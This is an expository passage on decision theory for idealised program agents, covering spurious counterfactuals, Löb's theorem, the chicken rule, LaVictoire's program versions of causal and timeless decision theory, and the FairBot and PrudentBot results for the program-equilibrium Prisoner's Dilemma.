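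A follow-up post from 2013, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, concedes that the world isn't divided into agents and non-agents, and gives this as a reason to care about how a program treats very simple opponents. One of its programs cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, even though it could get more by defecting. Outside a tournament, the same behaviour could mean making sacrifices for a natural process that would have done the same thing anyway.

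Soares and Fallenstein offer a more direct reply to Dai. They describe the whole environment as one program, without labelling its parts, and the agent may appear anywhere inside it, any number of times. The agent then searches for mathematical proofs of statements such as "if my algorithm outputs this policy, the environment produces that result". If the environment contains a disguised copy of the agent, a proof can take account of the copy even if nobody has identified it beforehand. The agent must still be found, but this happens through the proof, so the theorist no longer needs to draw the boundary by hand. The method also has serious drawbacks. It requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search will ever end, and it assumes an accurate description of the entire environment, which is a stronger form of perfect perception than LaVictoire's. Even with both,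 a valid proof about what would happen if the agent chose differently can still lead the agent to a bad choice.

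## Proofs that choice can go wrong without any errors

An agent can know everything about its situation, have nothing to remember and still choose badly. *Decision Theories* demonstrates this with LaVictoire's first program, which tries to prove what each option would pay and then takes the best one. Even when every statement it proves is true, such a program can miss most of the money it could have won.

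### Naive decision theory and the limits of inference

LaVictoire calls this rule naive decision theory. A program X that follows it works like this:

1. For each of its options, X tries to prove a statement of the form "if X outputs this option, the payoff is u", where u is a number.
2. If X finds such a statement for every option, it outputs the option with the highest u.
3. If X fails for any option, it plays a Nash equilibrium strategy.

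Against a program that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, X can prove that cooperating yields 10 and defecting yields 30, so it defects. Against a program too complicated to analyse, X defaults to the equilibrium strategy, which is also to defect. The rule looks safe because, at worst, X seems to play a strategy it could have played without reading any code.

X needs the fallback because no inference module can answer every question. Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) explains the halting problem as a contest between an agent and a predictor. Suppose a predictor could tell whether any program will eventually stop. A program could then run the predictor on its own code and do the opposite of its forecast, making the forecast wrong. The same argument applies to moves in a game. If a module predicted every program's move, a program could run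 the module on itself and make the other move. The module must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer, run forever or return "unknown", and only "unknown" is harmless.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem sets a similar limit on modules that search for proofs. In any consistent formal system that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted. Some of these statements are about what programs do, because arithmetic can encode statements about programs. A tournament could easily produce such cases, because X may be trying to deduce Y's output while Y is trying to deduce X's.

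Limiting the length of the proofs a module looks for ensures that it always stops. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use this kind of search for the programs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They assume that the formal system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, so a program can rely on any proof it finds. A failed search shows only that there is no proof within the limit, and the statement may still be true.

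Naive decision theory can cope with "unknown", since it has a fallback. Its real trouble comes when the inference module succeeds.

### How a true statement leads to the worse option

LaVictoire's example is a game with one player, in which X gets $1 for outputting a and $10 for outputting b. We would like X to go through these steps:

1. Prove "if X outputs a, the payoff is $1".
2. Prove "if X outputs b, the payoff is $10".
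3. Output b.

But X could also go through these, and be just as consistent:

1. Prove "X outputs a".
2. Prove "if X outputs a, the payoff is $1".
3. Prove "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0".
4. Output a.

The "if" in these proofs is material implication, so "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, and it is true whenever P is false. In the bad chain X outputs a, so "X outputs b" is false. "If X outputs b, the payoff is $0" is therefore true, even though the game pays $10 for b. "If X outputs b, the payoff is $10" is true as well. These two statements would conflict only if X did output b.

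LaVictoire calls the statement about $0 a spurious counterfactual because it is true only because X does not output b. The chain is circular but contains no false step. X outputs a because of what it has proved, and what it has proved is true because X outputs a.

It may still seem mysterious that X could prove "X outputs a" before it has chosen. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out the derivation for a similar game. Applied to the $1 and $10, it goes as follows:

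- Suppose that there is a proof that X outputs a.
- Then there is also a proof that X doesn't output b, and so a proof of "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0".
- If X finds that proof before the honest one about b, it compares $1 with $0 and outputs a.
- So if there is a proof that X outputs a, then X outputs a.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this last statement can also prove that X outputs a, so the proof we supposed at the start exists. The derivation works only if the system can establish which proof X would find first. Benson-Tilsen points out that this isn't always possible, because the same argument would then also prove that X outputs b, which is a contradiction. Whether naive decision theory fails therefore depends on the order in which X looks for proofs, which should be irrelevant.

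An agent can choose wrongly however long it reasons. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) show this in *Embedded Agency* with an agent that can take $5 or $10. It takes the $10 by default, and takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that the $5 is worth more. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. They admit that this design is slightly rigged, because finding a proof can only ever lead to the $5.

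People can also be trapped by their predictions about themselves. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) discusses Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in philosophy, who predicts that he won't write a review although he has strong reason to write it. Unlike X, the professor has evidence for his prediction, because he has a long record of procrastinating. X has no record of choosing a and no weakness that would make b difficult, and its prediction is true only because X acts on it.

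### Why the setting makes the fault visible

If a robot in an ordinary room picked up $1 and left $10 on the table, an engineer would probably check its camera first. In LaVictoire's game, errors in perception or memory can't be the explanation, so the fault must be in how X chooses. X treats a material implication as if it described what would happen, and better information about the game can't correct this.

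X gets into trouble because it can prove theorems about its own code, which few real agents can do. But a similar problem arises for agents that use probabilities, which suggests that the artificial setting isn't the only source of the fault. To work out the probability of a payoff given b, such an agent divides the probability of getting that payoff and choosing b by the probability of choosing b. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that is certain it won't choose b has to divide zero by zero.

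An agent that is slightly unsure of its choice avoids this division, but Soares and Fallenstein find that solution unsatisfactory. The agent may then evaluate an option using a misleading correlation, like the agent in the previous section that would take its best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. The objection does show that the exact failure in the $1 and $10 game requires unusual self-knowledge, but ordinary agents may still face the underlying problem of how to evaluate an option they aren't going to take.

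### Three repairs that fail

LaVictoire rejects the simplest repair, which is to forbid X to prove anything about its own output, because X could do so undetected. Gödel numbering codes statements about programs as statements about numbers, so X might prove what looks like an ordinary fact of arithmetic but is equivalent to "X outputs a". The spurious counterfactuals would then follow. X can't filter out all such statements, because no program can recognise every coded description of its own inference module.

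A stricter version would hide X's code from X and treat X's output as an unknown. This suits a puzzle that already specifies which parts of the world depend on the agent's choice. But an agent may need to discover that another program is a copy of itself, and without its own code it has nothing to compare the other program with.

One might also hope that X will find the genuine proof first because it is simpler. The genuine proof that b pays $10 needs only the code of the game, whereas a spurious one has to establish something about X. But LaVictoire suspected that if X's code became public before the tournament, rivals might write programs that led X to spurious counterfactuals about every move except the one they wanted it to make.

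Vladimir Slepnev soon proved that a version of this attack works. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, describes an agent that receives proofs from a separate search program. If the agent receives a valid proof that some action is best, it takes that action. Otherwise it works out what to do by itself. The world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The search program ignores every proof except a proof of this statement:

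"If the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 5, and if it doesn't, the payoff is at most 5."

If the statement is provable, the search program finds the proof and passes it to the agent, which takes action 1 and gets 5. The first half of the statement is then true, and the second half is also true because its condition is false. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The formal system can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable. The agent receives a valid proof, checks it correctly and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

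Somebody designed the search in this construction to ignore honest proofs, but Slepnev was more worried that the same thing could happen by accident. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before it pays the 10. The honest proof then gets much longer, because it has to follow the calculation, but the spurious proof stays about the same length. A sensible-looking search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could then find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent might choose the right action because of a spurious proof, so even a good result wouldn't show that the agent had evaluated its options properly.

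A commenter called gRR designed a game to fool an agent that searches for proofs itself, in order of length, and acts on the first proof that some option is best. The game searches up to a very large length, in a slightly stronger formal system, for a proof that the agent will output 1. If it finds one, the agent gets 5 for outputting 1 and 0 otherwise. If it doesn't, the agent gets 10 for outputting 2 and 0 otherwise. If the proof exists, then 1 is the best option, and the agent can work this out from the game's code. gRR argued, again using Löb's theorem, that the proof does exist and so the agent gets only 5.

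LaVictoire accepted this result, but it is less secure than Slepnev's. gRR's argument requires that the agent find no proof favouring another option. Slepnev questioned the step meant to rule out such proofs, and gave a case where two statements gRR had treated as incompatible were both true. gRR didn't reply, so the posted proof has a gap. The game also seems to break the tournament's rules, under which payoffs depend only on the two programs' outputs. A rival could get around this by putting the same search into an opponent, whose output would then depend on whether it found the proof.

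The last quick repair is for X to deduce its opponent's move instead of the payoff. X would prove statements such as "if X cooperates, Y defects" and then look up the payoff in a table. LaVictoire couldn't see how an opponent would exploit such a program in a plain Prisoner's Dilemma. However, X would have to assume the table was correct, because reading the payoffs from the game's code would bring back the original problem.

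Spurious counterfactuals about the opponent can also lead to bad choices. Suppose that X proves it will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. "If X takes one box, the predictor forecasts two" is then true, because X doesn't take one box. The table gives $0 for taking one box after that forecast and $1,000 for taking both, so X takes both and misses the million. Against an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, X could similarly prove "if X cooperates, the copy defects". It would then compare 10 for cooperating with 30 for defecting, and defect, although mutual cooperation would have given it 50.

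### Doing whatever one has proved one won't do

Nesov found a more successful repair in 2011. Before X compares its options, it checks whether the formal system proves that X will not take one of them. If so, X immediately takes that option. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

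In the game with $1 and $10, the system can prove from the game's code alone that a pays $1 and b pays $10. Suppose it could also prove "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0". The payoff can't be both $10 and $0, so the system could prove that X doesn't output b. The rule would then make X output b at once, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system can't do that, so it can't prove the spurious statement. X is left with the true payoffs and takes the $10.

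X never carries out its threat, because a sound system never proves that X will avoid an option. The rule protects X by preventing the system it uses to choose from proving what it will choose. An outside observer who assumes the system is sound can still work out that X will output b. Slepnev shows that the same agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and that the argument also applies to a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents.

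Benson-Tilsen shows that something like this rule is unavoidable for one class of agents. These agents know the order in which they test possible payoffs for each option. If one such agent, X, first tests $1 for option a and $0 for option b, it takes a. If it first tests $10 for both, it takes b. A proof that X won't output b would lead it to credit b with $10, the highest possible payoff, and therefore output b. As with the chicken rule, a sound system can't contain such a proof. Benson-Tilsen proves that starting with the highest possible payoff for every option is the only search order that guarantees the best result whatever the true payoffs are.

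That order protects an agent only when it is reasoning about itself. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) applies the same order to a program that always outputs Low, where the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. The program provably doesn't output Medium, so "if it outputs Medium, the payoff is 3" is true. If the search considers Medium before High, it wrongly picks Medium as the program's best option.

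The chicken rule is also hard to implement. Slepnev's version needs a halting oracle to determine whether a proof exists. Nesov offers a version without one, in which X guards against predicting itself only until it has had time to find the honest proofs. Two conflicting statements with proofs of length L yield a proof, slightly longer than 2L, that X won't take the option in question, so X has to check proofs up to at least that length. The programmer must therefore know L in advance. One reader objected that making X check longer proofs changes its code, which could make the honest proofs longer, and Nesov agreed that this was possible.

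Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that an agent able to rewrite itself would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities, because an agent that immediately takes any action it gives probability zero may just end up giving that action an infinitely small probability instead. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that even the final step of Slepnev's algorithm can fail, because it isn't always possible to determine which of two payoffs is larger when payoffs can be any real numbers.

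The rule also doesn't respond to evidence that falls short of proof. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it and at no other time, so a brain scan can reveal that it is about to choose 5. The scan is strong evidence about the choice, but it isn't a proof in the agent's formal system.

A misleading implication can be provable even when the system can't prove that the agent will avoid the option. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which option 2 pays 5, and option 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. Nearly all mathematicians think it is consistent, so option 1 should pay 10. The agent takes option 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so pays 10. But if the agent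 took option 1 because of such a proof, Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do that. This argument can be carried out within Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if the agent takes option 1, the payoff is 0". Peano arithmetic can't prove that the agent won't take option 1, so the chicken rule wouldn't detect the problem.

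Some readers suggested a less drastic remedy: giving every agent a small chance of acting at random. X could then never dismiss an option by proving that it won't take it. This would add the implementation errors that the tournament leaves out. Slepnev replied that in Newcomb's problem the result depends on whether the agent and the predictor's model of it make the same random slips. If they do, an accidental choice of one box goes with a full box, and the agent learns that one-boxing earns more. But somebody must have linked the two sources of randomness, which amounts to telling the agent where its copy is. If the slips are independent, the agent learns nothing about the predictor's model from an accidental choice of one box, and it still has to work out what the model would do if its own algorithm chose differently.

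LaVictoire concluded that programs needed a better way of using their inference modules, rather than better modules. His versions of causal and timeless decision theory replace the program's own code in the game with each possible output, so they never have to infer anything from a false statement about what they will do.

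## Proofs that programs reading each other can cooperate

The simplest programs that cooperate safely compare texts, as Howard's MIRROR and Tennenholtz's later version do. LaVictoire calls this kind of program a CliqueBot. If two programmers submit the same CliqueBot but one adds a comment to the code, the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each programmer gets 30 instead of 50.

Copy-matching needs no proofs or long searches, but it does need exact code, because one misread character makes the match fail, just as an added comment does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* compares a field of CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other programs to cooperate with, after checking that each would cooperate in return. But the programmer would then be doing all the reasoning, and the list wouldn't help with a program nobody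 had thought of. LaVictoire wanted a program that could work out for itself whether to cooperate.

### From a causal program to a timeless one

*Decision Theories* sets five conditions for an improvement on CDT:

- It should be at least as easy to formalise.
- Its answers should be at least as good as CDT's, including in games with one player and in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.
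- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it should achieve mutual cooperation with some opponents where CDT gets mutual defection. It should never cooperate with a defector, and arguably it should defect against an opponent that would cooperate regardless.
- It should take one box in Newcomb's problem.
- It should be reasonably simple, without a collection of special rules.

To have something to compare with, LaVictoire first writes CDT as a program X:

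1. X substitutes each pair of moves into the game's code and works out the payoffs.
2. X tries to deduce the opponent's move.
3. If it succeeds, X makes the move that pays best against that one. If it fails, X plays a Nash equilibrium strategy.

The first step avoids the spurious counterfactuals of the previous section, because the payoff for a pair of moves doesn't depend on which move X actually makes. The second step makes X causal, because X holds the opponent's move fixed while comparing its own options, though it may first have to work out what the opponent deduces about X. X therefore throws Paper against a program that always throws Rock, but it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against its own copy.

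*Decision Theories* shows that X has one kind of protection against exploitation. An opponent can push X below the payoff of X's worst Nash equilibrium only if the opponent itself does no better than it would in that equilibrium.

X does better in the Prisoner's Dilemma with an added rule to cooperate with copies of itself or programs it can show to be equivalent. LaVictoire could have added another rule for Newcomb's problem, but that would have broken his last condition. The rule for copies also misses many chances to cooperate. Some programs that improve on CDT cooperate with one another but treat third parties differently. X defects against these programs because they aren't equivalent to it.

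LaVictoire's next idea was to have X deduce, for each of its options, how the opponent would reply if X were replaced by a very simple program that always takes that option. X then chooses the option with the highest payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box for the program that always takes one box and leaves it empty for the program that always takes two, so X compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

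This first attempt at TDT still defects against itself. LaVictoire's later paper calls the program that always cooperates CooperateBot and the one that always defects DefectBot. X defects against both because their moves don't depend on its own. When X meets a copy of itself, it deduces that the copy would defect against both CooperateBot and DefectBot. X's method then values cooperating at 10 and defecting at 30, so both copies defect.

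X can also fail in Newcomb's problem. The predictor may be able to analyse the two simple programs but not X, which is more complicated. If it can't predict what X will do, it leaves the box empty. X still takes only that box, because the simple one-boxer would have found a million in it.

LaVictoire therefore added a check. Before acting, X tries to deduce the opponent's actual reply to X, and goes ahead only if it would get at least as much as the simple program did. If the check fails, X plays its equilibrium strategy. With this check, X takes one box only if it can deduce that the predictor is good enough to foresee that choice. But the check can only stop X from taking an option, so it doesn't help two copies that have both already chosen to defect.

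### The four functions

To cooperate with each other, copies need a wider range of simple programs to imitate. LaVictoire considers every function from the opponent's possible moves to X's own. For each function, he defines a program that tries to deduce the opponent's move and then makes the move the function assigns to it. If X has n options and the opponent has m, there are nᵐ functions, which gives 27 for Rock, Paper, Scissors and four for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows how each program does against an opponent Y that uses the finished version of TDT, assuming that the inference modules are good enough.

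| Function | Move if Y cooperates | Move if Y defects | What Y does | Payoff against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defects | 10 |
| Always defect | defect | defect | defects | 30 |
| Match | cooperate | defect | cooperates | 50 |
| Reverse | defect | cooperate | defects | 10 |

The matching program works like Newcomb's predictor, since it cooperates if it predicts cooperation. Y cooperates with it for the same reason that Y takes one box. Against the reversing program, Y can get 70 by defecting, so it defects. The matching program therefore does best against Y. X picks it, checks that Y would cooperate with X itself, and then cooperates.

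The finished program tries all the functions, picks the one that does best against its opponent, applies the check and makes the move the function's program would make. It gets the right answer in one-player and zero-sum games, and takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is good enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates with opponents that would take one box if the program were the predictor. None of its rules refer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, Newcomb's problem or copies.

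The check is difficult when X meets a copy of itself, Y. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so it isn't obvious that either proof can begin.

### Löb's theorem and the proof of cooperation

Löb's theorem, which M. H. Löb published in 1955, shows that both proofs exist. Take a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and write □S for "the system has a proof of S". The theorem is:

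If the system proves □S → S, then the system proves S.

A system can prove □S → S, the claim that S is true if the system proves it, only for statements S that it can prove anyway. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. Suppose the system proves □S → S, and add "S is false" as an extra axiom. The enlarged system then proves that the original system has no proof of S. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "S is false" causes a contradiction only if the original system proves S. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, which means that the original system proves S.

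Now take two conditional cooperators, each of which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B be "the second program cooperates". The argument runs as follows:

1. From the two programs' code, the system proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of A and a proof of B. So if □(A and B), then □A and □B.
3. By step 1, □A and □B together imply A and B.
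4. The system has now proved □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".
6. Each program finds the proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

The proof doesn't require the two programs to have the same text, so adding a comment to one of them makes no difference. But it uses all three idealisations. Step 1 requires exact code because it derives what each program does from its text. The symbol □ has the same meaning throughout, which assumes that the programs share a proof system. Step 6 assumes that each program searches long enough to find the proof.

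The argument leads to mutual cooperation, even though mutual defection looks just as consistent, because these programs cooperate when they find a proof and defect when they don't. Suppose two programs instead defect if they can prove that the other will defect, and cooperate otherwise. Both will defect, although their policy sounds more generous. The same six steps prove this if A and B now mean "the first program defects" and "the second program defects".

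Löb's theorem can also produce cooperation that the programmer doesn't want. LaVictoire considered a simpler rule for dealing with copies, under which X cooperates if it can prove that X and Y will make the same move. Suppose Y is CooperateBot. If there is a proof that the two moves match, X cooperates, and so they do match. Löb's theorem then implies that the proof exists. X therefore cooperates and gets 50, when it could have got 70 by defecting.

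### The gap in the 2012 proof

LaVictoire later added a warning to the top of his post on TDT that its main result was flawed as written. He had first thought the flaw was fatal, but then found a fix.

His argument for two copies of the TDT program used Löb's theorem much as the six steps above do. Let S be "Y cooperates with X". If there were a proof of S, X's check would succeed and X would cooperate. Y's check would then succeed too, so Y would cooperate. A proof of S would therefore make S true, so by Löb's theorem S is provable.

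The gap in the argument is the claim that X's check would succeed if S had a proof. *Decision Theories* allows an inference module to stop and return "unknown", in which case X plays its equilibrium strategy. If X stops after a million steps and the shortest proof takes two million, X defects even though a proof exists. No general procedure can fix this, because no program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof.

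Vladimir Nesov pointed out the problem and described three ways round it:

- An oracle could tell X whether a proof exists. The argument then works, but X is no longer a program that a computer could run.
- The programmer could work out a limit on the length of the shortest proof of S and make X search at least that far. X remains a real program, but somebody has to find the limit.
- X could keep searching until it finds a proof. It would then never give up too early, but against DefectBot it would never make a move at all.

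Another reader pointed out that Y's check requires a proof of T, but the informal argument shows only that T would be true. LaVictoire replied that the argument works once Nesov's points are addressed. A system that proves S can also prove that it proves S. If it can then show from X's code that X will find the proof, it can prove T.

### Deals without negotiation

LaVictoire describes each function as a deal that X might offer. The matching function, for example, is an offer to cooperate if the opponent does. X works out which deals the opponent would accept and picks the best one for itself. The check then confirms that the opponent will keep its side of the deal. Without it, an opponent could cooperate with the matching program but defect against X, getting 70 while X got 10.

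This version of TDT insists on the deal it ranks highest. In a game with several good deals, two such programs may rank different deals highest and end up with none, even if each would have accepted the other's. One reader described an opponent that cooperates 99 percent of the time if X always cooperates, which would give X an average of 49.6 points and the opponent 50.2. LaVictoire said that his program would defect against such an opponent if the opponent would have cooperated fully when that was the only way to get X to cooperate. Refusing leaves X 19.6 points worse off if the opponent also defects, but accepting would encourage others to make the same demand, or a worse one.

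Another reader thought that LaVictoire had overstated his result, because game theorists had long known that binding commitments solve most dilemmas. Submitting a program is a binding commitment if everyone knows that the code their opponents read is the code that will run. The reader also asked how any real agent could be so certain about another. The objection fairly describes what exact code provides, but a programmer who can make a commitment still has to choose which one to make. A CliqueBot is just as binding as a TDT program, yet two CliqueBots fail to cooperate if their code is formatted differently. LaVictoire's program can achieve mutual cooperation with a program written by someone who has never heard of it.

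### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) makes these ideas more rigorous. Mihaly Barasz, LaVictoire and four co-authors developed it at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. They study only the Prisoner's Dilemma, not general decision theories. Their agents are formulas of arithmetic instead of running programs. An agent cooperates with an opponent if its formula is true of the opponent's code number, and otherwise defects.

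This deals with the gap in the 2012 proof much as Nesov's oracle does. A formula such as "there is a proof that the opponent cooperates" is either true or false, even if no computer could ever determine which. This approach requires unlimited search. For programs that a computer could run, the paper instead uses versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. The six-step proof for conditional cooperators shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, which Slepnev had already proved in an unpublished draft. FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that no opponent ever defects while FairBot cooperates. This is because FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof that the opponent does too, and Peano arithmetic doesn't prove falsehoods. The paper's definition of unexploitable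 is stricter than the one LaVictoire used in 2012.

FairBot is unexploitable only if it reads the code its opponent actually runs. If a cheat shows it CooperateBot's code and then runs DefectBot, FairBot correctly proves that CooperateBot would cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 10.

Two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and they don't need the shared proof system used in the six steps. Their proof systems can differ as long as both can prove everything that some third system proves, and that third system can carry out the argument from Löb's theorem. For example, one FairBot could use Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the other could add the axiom that it is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but the FairBots still cooperate because the proof they need uses neither added axiom.

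A FairBot with the false axiom can be exploited, though it can still cooperate with other FairBots. An opponent that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent will always defect, assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the FairBot with the false axiom can prove that this opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 10.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because it's easy to prove that CooperateBot will cooperate. FairBot gets 50 when it could have got 70 by defecting. The authors count this as a fault, although many people would think it decent to repay unconditional trust. They think it is too easy to imagine CooperateBot as a person, and give the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but viruses rarely do that. With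 suitable payoffs, the virus is equivalent to CooperateBot, but nobody would feel obliged to repay it by going out and infecting their friends.

PrudentBot is designed to avoid this fault. It cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests, and it uses Peano arithmetic (PA) and a stronger system, PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent.

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
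2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The first test makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. The second is meant to exclude opponents that cooperate with everyone.

Suppose that PrudentBot plays FairBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects, since this follows directly from DefectBot's code. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, and PA would then be inconsistent. PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot therefore passes PrudentBot's second test, and PA can prove that it does.

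Only the first test remains, so PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that FairBot will, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot will. These are the two implications in step 1 of the earlier proof. The remaining steps are the same, so both programs cooperate and get 50.

PrudentBot needs the stronger system because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. To do so, PA would have to prove that it never proves a certain false statement. Any system that can prove this about even one statement can prove its own consistency, which PA can't do by Gödel's second theorem. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

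Suppose PrudentBot plays CooperateBot. PA proves that CooperateBot will cooperate, so CooperateBot passes the first test. It passes the second only if PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot never defects, and PA+1 doesn't prove falsehoods, so no such proof exists. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 70, and CooperateBot gets 10.

The full set of results is below, with the payoff to the program named at the left of each row.

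| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| DefectBot | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| FairBot | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| PrudentBot | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as each of the others in every column. Its matches with FairBot and with its own copies need exact code and enough search to find the proofs. They also need agreement about proof systems, but no more than two FairBots do. Its defection against CooperateBot depends on unlimited search in another way, because PrudentBot must act on the absence of a proof. A version that stops searching after a fixed number of steps also defects, because there is no proof to find.

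### Calculating the result of a match

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, which means their moves depend only on whether certain statements have proofs. These statements can be about what the opponent does against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. PrudentBot's list contains DefectBot, and FairBot's is empty.

If two programs each cooperated exactly when the other did, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent results. If one matched its opponent's move and the other reversed it, no result would be consistent. Modal agents avoid both problems because their moves depend on what is provable, and a theorem of provability logic guarantees exactly one consistent result. Provability logic treats □ as an operator with its own rules, as ordinary logic treats "and" and "not".

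The logic also gives a mechanical way to find the agents' moves, using levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, "S is provable" counts as true if S is true at every lower level. Every statement counts as provable at level 0, including contradictions, because there are no lower levels. The claim that PA is consistent is therefore false at level 0 and true from level 1 upwards. One works out each agent's move level by level until the moves stop changing, and these final moves are the ones the agents actually make.

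For example, when FairBot plays DefectBot, "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable at level 0, so FairBot cooperates at that level. At level 1 that statement no longer counts as provable, because DefectBot defected at level 0. FairBot defects at level 1 and every higher level, so it defects in the actual game.

In its second test, PrudentBot searches for a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot. This is equivalent to a proof in PA that if PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot. When the opponent is FairBot, this conditional holds at level 0, because PA counts as inconsistent there, and from level 1 up, because FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot therefore passes the test at every level. Both programs cooperate at level 0, so at level 1 each counts as having proved the other's cooperation, and they cooperate there and at every later level.

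If the opponent is CooperateBot, the statement holds at level 0 but fails at level 1, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore starts to defect at level 2, the first level with a failure below it.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot's move against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot's move against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
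| FairBot's move against PrudentBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot's move against CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |

Two of the authors wrote a program that does such calculations and used it to check the paper's results. It runs quickly enough to be useful because it never searches for a proof. It calculates what agents with unlimited search would do, even though no computer could run those agents.

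The calculation uses only the agents' formulas, so comments and spacing can't affect the result. A more general theorem says that a modal agent treats any two opponents alike if PA proves that they behave the same way towards everyone. CliqueBot can treat two such opponents differently, so it isn't a modal agent.

They also prove that PrudentBot needs something like its second test. Suppose that a modal agent checks only how its opponent acts towards the agent itself, and that PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent's tests therefore can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so the agent must cooperate with CooperateBot too. To distinguish them, it would have to check how they act towards a third program.

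### Why PrudentBot isn't the best possible program

There are several obstacles to defining a sense in which some modal agent might be the best of all. One is that opponents can punish an agent for doing well against others. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with an opponent only if it can prove that the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against PrudentBot. More generally, for any two modal agents that behave differently, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

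Whether a program can be exploited also depends on which opponents count, and it is unclear which should. JustBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot, because JustBot cooperates with it while it defects against JustBot's different text. But that program isn't a modal agent, and no modal agent can exploit JustBot, because JustBot behaves just as FairBot does.

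The third obstacle is opponents that take too long to show they will cooperate. WaitFairBot is a family of agents, one for each number K. Each defects at every level up to K, as DefectBot does, and after that cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every level from K upwards. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot starts doing so at some level. If K is higher than that level, the agent is already defecting at level K, so WaitFairBot never starts to cooperate and both get 30. An agent could avoid this for one value of K by waiting longer before defecting, but no modal agent that defects against DefectBot can avoid it for every K.

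The authors still regard PrudentBot as good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some opponents, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, ignore predictions, and others respond to them sensibly, but nobody has much reason to build a TrollBot. The authors admit they have no formal version of this argument. They also don't claim that intelligent agents will cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas, since real agents lack perfectly reliable access to each other's code and might need impossibly long computations. They think governments and companies resemble their agents more than individual people do, but that applying the theorems even to these would not be straightforward.

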